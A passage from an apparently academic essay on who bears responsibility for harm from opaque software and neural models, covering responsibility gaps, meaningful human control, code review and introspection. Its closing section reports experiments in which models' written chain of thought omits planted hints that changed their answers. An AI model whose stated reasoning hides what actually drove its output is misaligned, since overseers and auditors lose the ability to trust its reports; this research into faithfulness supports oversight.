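They write that reason-giving AI "often constitutes the most suitable way" of ensuring that someone can be responsible, and they explicitly leave open that other methods may suit other situations. This is much weaker than saying that nobody can be responsible without it. In one place, they do claim that an explanation is necessary. They say that in many disagreements where the user's own reasons are inconclusive, he can bear direct responsibility "just in case" (in philosophical usage, if and only if) he has a suitable explanation.

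Even there, a track record might take the place of reasoning that can be inspected. If Herbert knew that the system had been right in 80 of its last 100 disagreements with him, following it would not be arbitrary. The paper concedes this in a note, but replies that the two records may be equally good and that in hiring it is hard to establish a record at all. That is fair for hiring, since a company rarely finds out how well the people it rejected would have done. But a radiologist who disagrees with a cancer detector can often wait for the biopsy, and after a few hundred biopsies the hospital will know whether to trust the radiologist or the detector.

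A track record would not help with Herbert's first problem, though. He could know that the system picks good managers four times out of five and still not know that it is rejecting April because she is Black. To find that out, he needs either its reasons or an experiment. He could resubmit April's application with only her race changed, then with a different college and postcode, and compare the rankings. If changing her race alone moved her into the top three, he would know enough to be responsible for what he did next, even if no one had explained the model. But such an experiment could easily miss a bias that depends on an unexpected combination of details, and an explanation would be more useful in that case.

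The engineer who approves a system for release has an advantage over Herbert, who has to decide about April this week with one application in front of him. If her judgement conflicts with the test results, she can usually postpone the release and run more tests. If she chooses not to, she fully understands that decision.

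## Can someone be responsible for software whose reasoning nobody can inspect?

An engineer can explain why she approved a neural model for release even if she cannot explain why it produces a particular output. Several philosophers and computer scientists think that people can be responsible for opaque software on this or a similar basis. They disagree about whether the basis is the decision to release the software, evidence that it works, a design that keeps people in control, or a rule that settles in advance who must answer for it.

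### The reasons for releasing a system

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that people who call a system inscrutable are wrong to look for reasons in the system rather than in the people who designed, built and deployed it. Those people judged the system fit for some purpose, so they must have had grounds, which an outsider can ask for and criticise. Investigators may find no useful answer to why a detector missed a particular van, but they can ask an engineer why she thought it was ready for motorways, and they learn something even if she has no answer.

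According to Kroll, outsiders can understand a system through its design or through its behaviour. To understand the design, they need to know who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and how the designers know the finished system does what they wanted. To understand the behaviour, outsiders measure the system's inputs, its outputs and their effects. Kroll's example is an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that rates how likely arrestees are to be arrested again. ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

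The question about alternatives is especially useful after an accident. Suppose the carmaker decided not to add radar to its camera-based obstacle detector, to save 40 euros per car. If radar would have found the broken-down van, the crash was a consequence of that decision, and whoever made it has to defend the saving. An auditor can establish all this without inspecting the detector's weights.

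Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. He rejects the excuse that the effects of complicated software are unforeseeable, which he regards as an apology in advance for whatever goes wrong. He does not ask for perfect foresight, but he notes that societies punish doctors who fall below an accepted standard of care, even though doctors cannot foresee the outcome of every treatment. He also points out that some people can foresee effects that others miss. The spread of fake news on social media, for example, may have been much more obvious in advance to activists and journalism scholars than to programmers. A company whose engineers foresaw nothing may therefore be at fault for not asking anyone else.

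Kroll is too confident that the reasons will be available to audit. He writes that information about design decisions is always available, but also that badly documented development is remarkably common and that the people who need design information for a review generally can't get it. A reason that only a former engineer remembers is of no use to an investigator. Missing records weaken his claim about understanding more than his claim about responsibility, because a company that can't say why it released a product has failed to do something well within its power.

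A harder problem is that malpractice presupposes a standard of good practice. Surgeons know roughly what a competent surgeon would have done, but it is much less clear how much testing a competent engineer would have done before releasing a network that works from camera images. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) objects that this comes close to begging the question, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also don't want engineers to set the standard alone. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying exclusively on doctors' opinions,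 which can be too conservative or reflect the profession's own interests.

Some conduct is inexcusable even without a settled standard. Perhaps nobody knows how many night-time images a detector needs, but a carmaker that tested its detector only by day and sold it for use at night would probably fail any defensible standard.

By Kroll's argument, the person who approves the release is accountable, provided that an authority with the power to judge her asks for her reasons. He notes that authorities sometimes have all the data they need and do nothing with it. The approver is to blame only if her reasons were bad. If they were good and the detector fails anyway, she can fully account for her decision, and the woman in the van may still have nobody to blame or to pay her medical bills.

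### Choosing to have nobody responsible

Matthias presented the responsibility gap as a consequence of machines that society will not give up. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies that if a gap appears, people will have chosen it. They would have to build, sell and use machines that nobody understands or controls, and also agree that nobody answers for what those machines do. People can accept the machines without agreeing to this. For example, a city could allow lifts that adjust themselves in ways nobody can follow and still hold the manufacturers responsible for every passenger left waiting.

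Johnson also denies that engineers will inevitably build such machines. Funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence which technologies succeed. A report for the US Department of Defense suggested at the time that future military technology would focus less on autonomous robots and more on robots that support human decisions. She worries that talk of an inevitable gap makes people comfortable with the idea and distracts them from designing machines for which someone can be responsible.

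This is a good reply to the claim that opaque technology *must* leave nobody responsible. It is less effective against Matthias's complaint that blaming people without control would be unjust. Johnson treats the responsibility at issue as accountability, which she defines as Bovens does, and accountability depends on shared norms and expectations. Those expectations can be unfair. A village might agree to hold its baker accountable for the weather, but he still would not deserve blame when it rained. We cannot explain why the agreement is unfair without mentioning his lack of control, which is the basis of Matthias's complaint.

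Johnson argues for keeping people responsible because it puts pressure on developers to make their products safe. That supports making the carmaker explain its failures, and probably making it pay for them, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company deserves blame. She also concedes that people might one day accept an arrangement in which no human is responsible, and denies only that technology could force them to accept it.

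### The drunk and the parent

A footnote in Bechtel's *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks* (1996) discusses whether the decision to create an unpredictable machine can itself deserve blame. The philosopher Larry May had suggested to Bechtel in conversation that designers might be like people who get drunk. A drunk person's behavior is hard to predict, but people still hold him responsible for getting drunk. Perhaps they should treat designers the same way if the designers know that their systems will behave in ways they cannot foresee.

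Bechtel thinks designers are more like parents. People build AI systems because they expect them to do a great deal of good, just as parents hope their children will do good, even though some grow up to cause great harm. Parents who did their best to raise their children properly are not morally responsible for what those children do as adults. By the same reasoning, Bechtel says, designers who took due precautions are not responsible for their artificial agents.

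The comparison with parents works badly for an obstacle detector, which can never take over responsibility for what it does, as an adult child can. Bechtel has a different kind of machine in mind. In another note, he assumes that researchers will go on to develop artificial agents that make decisions much as humans do and have motives of their own. Engineers also have much more power over a detector than parents have over a child. They can test it on ten thousand simulated motorways and recall it when a fault appears, so "due precautions" should require a good deal more of engineers than of parents.

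May's comparison has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the benefits. A better comparison might be to someone who takes a hay fever tablet that makes her drowsy. Nobody would blame her for taking it, because she has a good reason to, but people would blame her if she then drove to work. Similarly, the benefits of an opaque model can justify building it without justifying its use on every road.

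May and Bechtel could agree about a designer who takes no precautions, but they differ about a careful one. If knowingly creating something unpredictable were always a fault, a carmaker would be to blame for every miss by a detector far safer than human drivers, which is hard to believe. Bechtel's position is more plausible in this case, but it doesn't cover what the careful designer owes the people her system harms. Like the researcher whose AI agent misdirected a manuscript, she may still owe them an explanation.

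### Relying on software that works

If nobody can read a model, the most obvious precaution is to test whether it works. Medicine is a good field for considering whether that is enough, because doctors are used to giving reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) discusses a demanding form of justification that Swartout described for expert systems. It has to show why the system's actions are reasonable given the principles of the field, and it draws on causal knowledge. A readable program might contain this knowledge, or an expert might supply it. But London notes that the most powerful machine learning methods often trade people's access to what the machine has learned for greater accuracy.

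Durán and Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people are justified in trusting a computer simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, even if nobody can inspect its reasoning. A simulation can involve far more steps than any person could check. They call their view computational reliabilism, after process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán has since extended the view to algorithms in general. He looks for the justification of an output outside the algorithm, whereas people who demand transparency try to justify it by what they can show about the algorithm's inner workings.

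Doctors already rely on treatments they cannot fully explain. Scientists still debate how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but anaesthetists use them every day because trials and long experience have shown what each dose does. An anaesthetist who waited for a complete theory would do far more harm than good. Relying on reasons she can follow may also lead a doctor to worse decisions. London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* claims that professionals routinely overrate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and underrate statistical methods, despite robust evidence that these methods often do better. A doctor who ignores an accurate model because she cannot follow its reasoning therefore has to justify that decision too.

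Reliability alone does not settle whether someone acted responsibly. Suppose two hospitals buy the same cancer detector. One first tests it on 500 of its own past patients, while the other relies on the manufacturer's brochure. The detector later misses a tumour at each hospital. It is equally reliable in both places, so under a simple version of reliabilism the doctors' beliefs are equally justified, even though only the first hospital took care to check the detector.

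*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that when an error could have serious moral or legal consequences, people who want to act responsibly have to assess how trustworthy a system is, not simply assume that it is right.

They also have to ask which people it is reliable for. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) imagines a skin-cancer detector that is right 94% of the time. If it examines 10,000 patients, it makes 600 errors. Suppose 300 of these are among the 1,000 patients with dark skin. The detector is then right for 70% of them and for 96.7% of everyone else. The 94% figure is true overall but badly misleading for a dark-skinned patient. The hospital can measure accuracy separately for dark-skinned patients, but only if someone thinks of doing so.

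Even complete knowledge of the error rates would justify only a belief about someone, and acting on that belief needs further justification. Kroll describes a lending model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Well-dressed people may well repay more often, but Kroll says a lender should reject such a model because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and borrowers could easily exploit the rule. An applicant refused a loan because of her worn coat could also complain that, even if people who dress like her default more often, this doesn't make the refusal fair. As in April's case, nobody could tell from the model's overall success rate that the coat was the reason.

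Evidence that software is reliable mainly affects whether people are to blame for its errors, and it more often counts against blaming them than for it. A doctor who follows a well-tested detector is not to blame for a tumour it misses, whereas one who never asked about the tests may be. The first doctor can also explain why she generally follows the detector, but she cannot tell the patient why it failed in his case. The evidence also does not determine who should compensate him.

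### Designing software to follow human reasons

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to ensure, before anything goes wrong, that someone will be able to take responsibility. They divide the responsibility gap into at least four problems. A culpability gap arises when people act wrongly but all have legitimate excuses. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A public accountability gap arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

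Opaque models are only one cause of these gaps. Officials who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion in deciding cases. As governments computerised, much of that discretion passed to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that may be unwilling to disclose how their systems work. A benefits office can therefore be unable to explain its decisions even when the program is readable, because a contractor keeps the code secret.

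Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that explainable algorithms are enough to close responsibility gaps. Experts might be able to explain a complex system only slowly, to a small audience, and after a failure, when it is too late to prevent it. They also deny that explanations are always necessary. A military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it kills. So can the manager of a car company who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict or explain what it will do. They are less sure that the developers are culpable, since developers have less power over such decisions. This reservation matters because the engineer who best understands a model's limits is often not the person who decides to sell it.

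Their proposal is a version of meaningful human control, an idea that came out of debates about autonomous weapons and that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed into a philosophical theory in 2018. It places two conditions on the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations:

- **Tracking:** the arrangement must demonstrably respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
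- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, there must be at least one person involved in design, development or use who knows enough about what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be able to live up to that role.

The two-weight braking network, which brakes too late above 36 m/s, can fail both the tracking and tracing conditions. Everyone involved wants the car to stop before it hits something. At 40 m/s the car does not respond to that reason, so tracking fails. The engineers can fix this without changing the weights by adding a line of code that uses the original written formula above 36 m/s. Tracing fails if the test engineer knows about the limit but has no say in the release, and the manager who approves the release doesn't know about the limit. The test engineer could fix this by telling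 the manager.

Neither condition requires the machine to understand anybody's reasons, because the people around it can respond to them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think even an unsupervised self-driving car could meet both conditions if it kept to a dedicated lane with signs it could read. Most autonomous weapons on a present-day battlefield probably could not, nor could a system that reprograms itself in ways its designers can't show to be acceptable.

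Tracking also draws attention to people other than the one nearest the machine. In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator on board. The legal process focused on the operator, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the car was on that road because Uber wanted to test features that were not yet safe and Arizona's authorities wanted to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities both bear some culpability, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

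The car was following Uber's plans quite well when it killed the pedestrian, so tracking must mean responding to the reasons that *ought* to count. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which reasons those are.

It must also be possible to show that a system responds to the right reasons, and opacity makes this difficult. A car with automatic braking might stop for every broken-down van in its tests because it detects the vans, or because it detects their flashing hazard lights. People want the car to stop because something is in the way, and if it stops for the lights, it follows that reason only by luck. Engineers can switch the lights off and test again, but the car may also rely on a coincidence that nobody has thought of. They can often show that an opaque system fails to track the right reasons, but they can seldom be sure that it does track them.

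Where both conditions hold, someone can fairly be blamed for a wrong decision, and someone can explain it. But the conditions are requirements for designers, and a company that ignored them may have no such person when its product hurts someone. They also don't settle who pays compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave to future work how far their approach closes the gaps.

### Assigning responsibility by rule

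Even when a company has not put anyone in a position to take responsibility, a legislature or professional body can decide who is accountable. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm caused by computers. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues have since applied these barriers to machine learning.

She called one barrier "many hands". Many people write a piece of software, and it depends on other people's programs and hardware, so it is hard to say whose mistake caused a failure. With a trained model, even more people are involved, including those who chose the data, defined the task, compared the candidate models and monitored the one selected. Developers also often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If that model causes harm in a specialised use, the fault may lie with the company for never stating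 what the model was for, or with the developers for never checking that it suited their purpose. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms technically difficult but not impossible.

Another barrier to responsibility is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. For ordinary software this was often an obvious excuse, but it sounds more convincing for trained models, because even very good ones make errors. Experts are usually suspicious of a model that scores 100%, since it may have fitted its training examples too closely to handle new ones.

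People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. When the skin-cancer detector misses a tumour, its developers can say that it is performing exactly as promised, but people decided to accept 94% accuracy. If the patient rejects this excuse, the developers can call his case a bug, and if he rejects that too, they can go back to the error rate. They might even blame chance, because training the same model on the same data in a different order can change how well it detects tumours. But somebody decided how many versions to train and which one to use.

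The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products do. Some suppliers of trained models refuse independent audits, claiming that the models are trade secrets, and some manufacturers blame accidents on users who misunderstood an unclear or misleading product.

Cooper and colleagues think that rules can weaken all four barriers. A rule has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not have caused the harm directly. It might be accountable because it can afford to pay, can explain what happened, or has authority over the people involved. Cooper and colleagues recommend standards of care and audits at every stage of a model's development. For harms with many contributors, they recommend strict liability for whoever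 is best placed to prevent them, so that victims no longer bear losses caused by bad luck.

Their evidence that the barriers can be overcome comes from research on discrimination. Many computer scientists treated discriminatory outputs as something developers should correct, rather than dismissing them as bugs or as an unavoidable property of machine learning, and designed training methods to reduce unfairness. This shows that a profession can change what it accepts as an excuse, though a new training method does not by itself make anyone accountable to the people an earlier model harmed.

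A rule can make someone liable or oblige them to explain, but it cannot make them blameworthy. Johnson reports that Nagenborg and colleagues consider responsibility for machines engineers can't control to be part of being an engineer. This is reasonable if the engineer knew what she was accepting and has the authority to stop a release. If the rule doesn't require that authority, a company could have a junior engineer sign for a product she had no power to change, and then publicly name her as the person responsible when it failed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's tracing condition is a useful test of such rules because it excludes people who lack the knowledge or ability to do what the role demands.

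Strict liability has different weaknesses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that rich companies can easily afford to pay, and that liability does not cover risky behaviour that causes no provable harm. A carmaker that releases an untested detector pays nothing if it happens to hurt nobody. Cooper and colleagues point out that being liable is also not the same as being accountable. A carmaker could pay the injured woman promptly and in full without ever telling her why it thought the detector was ready. If legislators want her to have an explanation as well as the money, they have to require it separately.

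## How well do people understand and inspect human-written code?

Matthias and Bartlett both contrast neural models with programs whose programmers can explain them. However, the computer scientist Peter Naur thought that even a well-documented program could become impossible to understand fully. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build, and that the program and its documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory of something can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

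### What programmers know beyond the text

Naur's first case concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on a different machine. Group A gave them the annotated program, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler, even though the documents discussed those facilities at length. The additions would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A spotted this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the new programmers' additions had made it useless.

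The braking rule can illustrate what group B was missing. Suppose the manufacturer wants the car to brake for a cyclist riding ahead of it at a steady 5 m/s. Someone who understands the rule will replace the car's speed in both terms with the difference between the two speeds. At 20 m/s, the car then starts to brake 41.3 m from the cyclist. A newcomer might keep the old formula and subtract 20 m whenever the obstacle is a cyclist, which gives 43.3 m. Both versions pass a test at 20 m/s. But at 10 m/s, the car needs 9.6 m and the newcomer's version gives it only 3.3 m, so it hits the cyclist before the brakes engage.

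Naur says that programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that its documents cannot do for them. They can relate each part of the program to the part of the world it deals with, explain why it is as it is, and see how to change it to meet a new demand. The last ability depends on noticing that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thinks written criteria cannot capture this kind of resemblance, just as they cannot capture the resemblance between two faces.

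In his view, even the original programmers can't write down all their reasons. An engineer can justify the 1.5-second delay by citing a brake test, but she also had to judge that the test was relevant to cars with worn brakes. She might cite a rule for that too, but she would then have to judge whether the rule applied. An outsider can challenge such judgements but should not expect to find a complete chain of reasons behind them.

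Naur describes a program as dead once the team that had its theory has dissolved, even if the program still produces useful results. He calls recovering the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and advises a new team to discard the text and start again. But he also makes the much weaker claim that reviving a program is costly and may produce a theory different from the original. His evidence supports the weaker claim better, since it consists of two cases he knew at first or second hand, and in one of them a second group finished a working compiler, though with help.

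His other case, a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production, is closer to an accident investigation. The producer's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on the system full-time for several years. They relied almost entirely on memory and the annotated program, and could not think of any other document that would help. Customers' programmers, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers solved easily.

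An investigator who arrives after a crash is in the same position as the customers. He may not need the whole theory, since a log, a requirement and a few lines of code were enough to find the missing delay term. He is more likely to need the programmers to answer questions nobody anticipated, such as whether anyone had thought about wet roads.

### Documents that tidy up the design

Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, expected more from documents, though they were realistic about how people design software. They say that no one has ever developed a system in the ideal way, deriving the program from its requirements much as mathematicians derive a theorem from axioms, and that probably no one ever will. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers discover important details halfway through, and then try to save as much finished work as they can. They also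 reuse old software to save money, and sometimes take on a project to try out a favourite idea.

Parnas and Clements advise designers to "fake" the ideal process by writing the documents it would have produced. These cover the requirements first, then how the program is divided into parts, how the parts connect and how each part works inside. If a fact is missing, the designers mark the gap. If they later change a decision, they rewrite the document that records it and all the subsequent ones as though the change had been part of the original design. Parnas and Clements compare this to mathematicians polishing a proof before they publish it, since readers want to know whether the theorem is true, not how it was discovered.

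Such a reconstruction can help an auditor decide whether a design is safe, but it can mislead him about whether the programmer was careful. Suppose a programmer copied the 1.5-second delay from an older car to save time. Colleagues later measured the new car's brakes, found that they take hold within 1.4 seconds, and cited the measurement in the design document. The document now contains a good reason for the number, which the auditor can check by repeating the measurement. But it does not show that the programmer copied the number without knowing whether it suited the new car.

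Investigators who have to decide on blame therefore need the dated history of changes as well as the polished documents. Parnas and Clements depart from the ideal by recommending a record of every alternative the designers considered and why they rejected it. This would help investigators because it would include decisions such as leaving out radar to save 40 euros per car. But the record would omit alternatives that nobody considered, and the people who write it are often the ones it might embarrass.

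Trying to write the reconstruction also tests the design. A lecture slide in the University of Washington's *Rational design process* treats failure to write one as a sign that the design lacks clarity. Success is weaker evidence that the design is good, since a fluent writer can defend a bad one. *How to Fake a Rational Design Process using the SCR Method* (Bharadwaj, 2003) proposed making the documents formal so that software tools could help people assess their quality. Such a tool might detect two rules that require different braking distances at the same speed, but it could not check whether the car really slows at 6 m/s² in the rain.

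Parnas and Clements claim that newcomers with good documents don't have to depend completely on the old staff. They support this with a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Years after the software entered service, testers still used the document extensively to choose their tests, and others used it to describe what a proposed change must and must not affect. This is one success, and Parnas and Clements had promoted the method themselves. It is also compatible with Naur's compiler story, because the A-7E document specified what the software had to do, whereas group B needed to know how best to extend a design. Documents seem to be better at preserving knowledge of what software has to do, which is usually what an accident investigator needs first.

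### Reading code for defects

Even people who have the program, its documents and enough time will overlook defects. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer Mark Seemann (2026) writes that when he heard of colleagues releasing code they had not read, he wondered how they could know it was correct. But he concedes that reading code "was never foolproof". Programmers often believe that code does one thing when it does something slightly different. He cites the programming handbook *Code Complete* for research suggesting that reviews are among the more effective ways of finding bugs, but adds that some errors survive even critical, systematic inspection.

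Additional reviewers help only if they miss different defects. Suppose a program has 50 defects and each reviewer finds 30 of them. If their misses are independent, a second reviewer will find about 12 of the remaining 20, leaving 8. But suppose 10 of the defects are missing checks that neither the author nor any reviewer thinks of. Each reviewer still finds 30 defects, but two together leave 12 or 13 if their other misses are independent, and a hundred would still leave 10.

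Missing code is hard to notice because the remaining code can look sensible. The line that compares the distance with v²/12 uses the correct formula for the distance a car needs to stop once its brakes have taken hold, so a reviewer who reads it without checking the requirement may see nothing wrong.

The Heartbleed bug was an omission of this kind in OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. One computer could send another a short message and state its length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could therefore send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next to the message in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords. Anyone could read the code, but the bug remained in released versions for about two years, until 2014.

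A reviewer's approval therefore shows only that someone looked at the code and found no defects. Whether he is to blame for missing a defect depends on what a competent reviewer would have found in the time available. He has a poor excuse if he approved the braking function without opening the requirement, and a better one if the requirement also omitted the delay.

### Can people report their own reasons?

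Asking the programmer may not fill the gaps in the record, because people can be wrong about why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews psychological evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their responses. A person may not notice something that influenced her, may not notice her own response, or may notice both without realising that one affected the other. According to Nisbett and Wilson, when she tries to explain herself, she picks a cause that seems plausible given her general beliefs about what makes people act, rather than observing the actual cause.

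Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is less conclusive than the fame of their 1977 paper suggests. Critics complained that the two never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several studies by Nisbett and his associates used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of these studies found clear evidence that participants did have access to their reasons. In the comments on *The Limits of Introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader traced a well-known example about electric shocks and a pill to its source. The experiment, as published in 1966, did not report what participants thought about the pill's effect on their tolerance of pain, and the 1977 paper had relied on additional, unpublished data. It is reasonable to conclude that people sometimes sincerely misreport their reasons, but not that they always do.

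The programmer might say, without lying, that she assumed a deceleration of 6 m/s² because of track tests, when in fact she remembered the figure from an old project. Investigators can't observe her reasoning, but they can check whether the tests took place before she chose the figure, whether she had access to the results and whether the results support it. They should also give more weight to a note from the day of the change than to her memory two years later. In one set of experiments, people who recounted their thoughts after a task forgot or invented a substantial amount in every task.

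### Is there a double standard?

If people are this opaque, it may be unfair to demand more transparency from machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Judges give reasons, but those reasons may conceal motives the judges are barely aware of. One review found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. A sentencing judge can say how much weight she gave to each factor, but not how her brain arrived at those weights. Appeals offer limited protection because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was credible.

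A committee of the British House of Lords nevertheless wrote in 2018 that AI that could substantially affect someone's life was unacceptable unless it could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that if this standard requires access to the inner workings of a decision, no human decision-maker meets it, and that imposing it on machines could prevent better systems from being used.

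Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. A physical explanation refers to matter and forces, a design explanation to how the parts work together, and an intentional explanation to beliefs and desires. We can explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give roughly comparable explanations. An insurer's model might list the factors that raised a driver's premium, or show that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. They say the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides, but they allow a stricter standard for machines that could be far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

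Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should in some situations be held to a higher standard of transparency than people. One of their examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability system, which then pushed the nose down. In an intentional explanation, the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. This omits the design fault that mattered, heavy reliance on one sensor. Engineers can often provide and change an algorithm's design, but nobody can do this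 for a human brain. They conclude that people bear more responsibility for an algorithm's decisions than for one another's, and should by default demand more transparency from algorithms.

Their other argument is that some models have no intelligible reasons to report. An image classifier might detect dogs partly by calculating

x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³,

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. Nobody knows which belief about dogs, if any, this corresponds to. A second program could supply a readable approximation, but people could not check whether it was faithful to the original. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that design explanations are still available for such models. That is true, but a list of a large network's calculations would not tell an engineer why it missed a van.

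In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but argues that human opacity is less dangerous because human minds evolved slowly, in similar environments, and their hidden processes are fairly uniform. AI systems change quickly and vary with their data and goals, so they may fail in unfamiliar ways, including new and better-hidden forms of racism. Hill offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible for code review. Reviewers know that programmers forget special cases and confuse units because they make the same mistakes themselves. But they also share blind spots, as in the example of the ten missing checks.

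Zerilli and colleagues make a good case about judges and loan officers, but it applies less well to programmers. A judge's brain produces every one of her decisions, whereas a programmer comes up with a rule once and the computer then follows it without her. Nobody has to know how she thought of the braking rule 1.5v + v²/12 to work out when the car will brake. Replacing a judge with a neural model may exchange one opaque decision-maker for another, but replacing the written braking rule with a large neural model removes something people could read.

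They are also too quick to dismiss the objection that algorithms cannot be punished. They reply that punishment exists to counter bad motives, which machines don't have. But the companies that sell the machines have motives, such as saving 40 euros on radar, and outsiders need enough information to tell whether those motives influenced the design.

### What a human author adds

People can settle disagreements about what a program does by reading its code. If a programmer insists that she allowed for a braking delay, a reviewer can read the relevant line and see that she did not. The rules of the programming language determine what the line means, whatever she intended. The reviewer could not settle the disagreement by reading a neural model's weights, but he could by reading a program that a neural model had written.

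A human author can answer questions that the documents don't cover. Group A, for example, could judge proposals that group B made after the documentation was written. An investigator can likewise ask the programmer what she would have done about wet roads, whom she consulted and what would have changed her mind, then compare her answers with the code, the dated notes and her colleagues' accounts. She may also tell him that she never thought about rain. A polished design document would leave that out, but he needs to know it to decide whether she was careless.

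The law may direct questions about a program to an organisation rather than an individual. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that when agencies use AI to help make decisions, they should explain those decisions to the same standard as before. The agency then remains fully responsible, and people can question it in ordinary language. But an organisation can answer only if someone there still understands the program. Naur wanted new programmers to learn a program by working alongside people who already understood it, and he wanted employers to give programmers permanent positions with a status like that of engineers and lawyers. A company that dismisses the whole team after release loses the people who could best explain the program after an accident.

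## Can a neural model's account of itself be audited?

If a neural model wrote the braking function and the company has kept the weights, an investigator can ask the model why the line compares the distance with v²/12 and leaves out the delay, even years after the team has left. Suppose the reply is that, according to a comment elsewhere in the program, the sensor module already adds the delay. A human programmer could have had the same reason, and it would count in her favour. But the investigator first has to find out whether the comment influenced how the model wrote the line.

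For an audit, the reply has to be faithful, meaning that the comment was among the factors that produced the line. It also has to cover the case that failed, because a model that usually follows comments may not have followed this one. And it should predict what the model will do with new inputs, which is the part an investigator can check. If the comment was the reason, deleting it and repeating the request many times should usually bring the delay back. People sometimes misreport their reasons too, but an investigator can't run this test on a programmer, because she would remember the comment.

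Engineers can look for an account of a model's reasoning in the text a language model writes before it answers, in the computation inside the model, or in a model simple enough for people to read.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Investigators already read it after incidents involving AI agents. The answer may depend on something missing from the text, even though the text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

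In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions and checked whether a model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Richard Young's summary of their results in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission.

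Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then answered them again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from an answer key obtained without permission. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with text hints. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model used made little difference to this rate.

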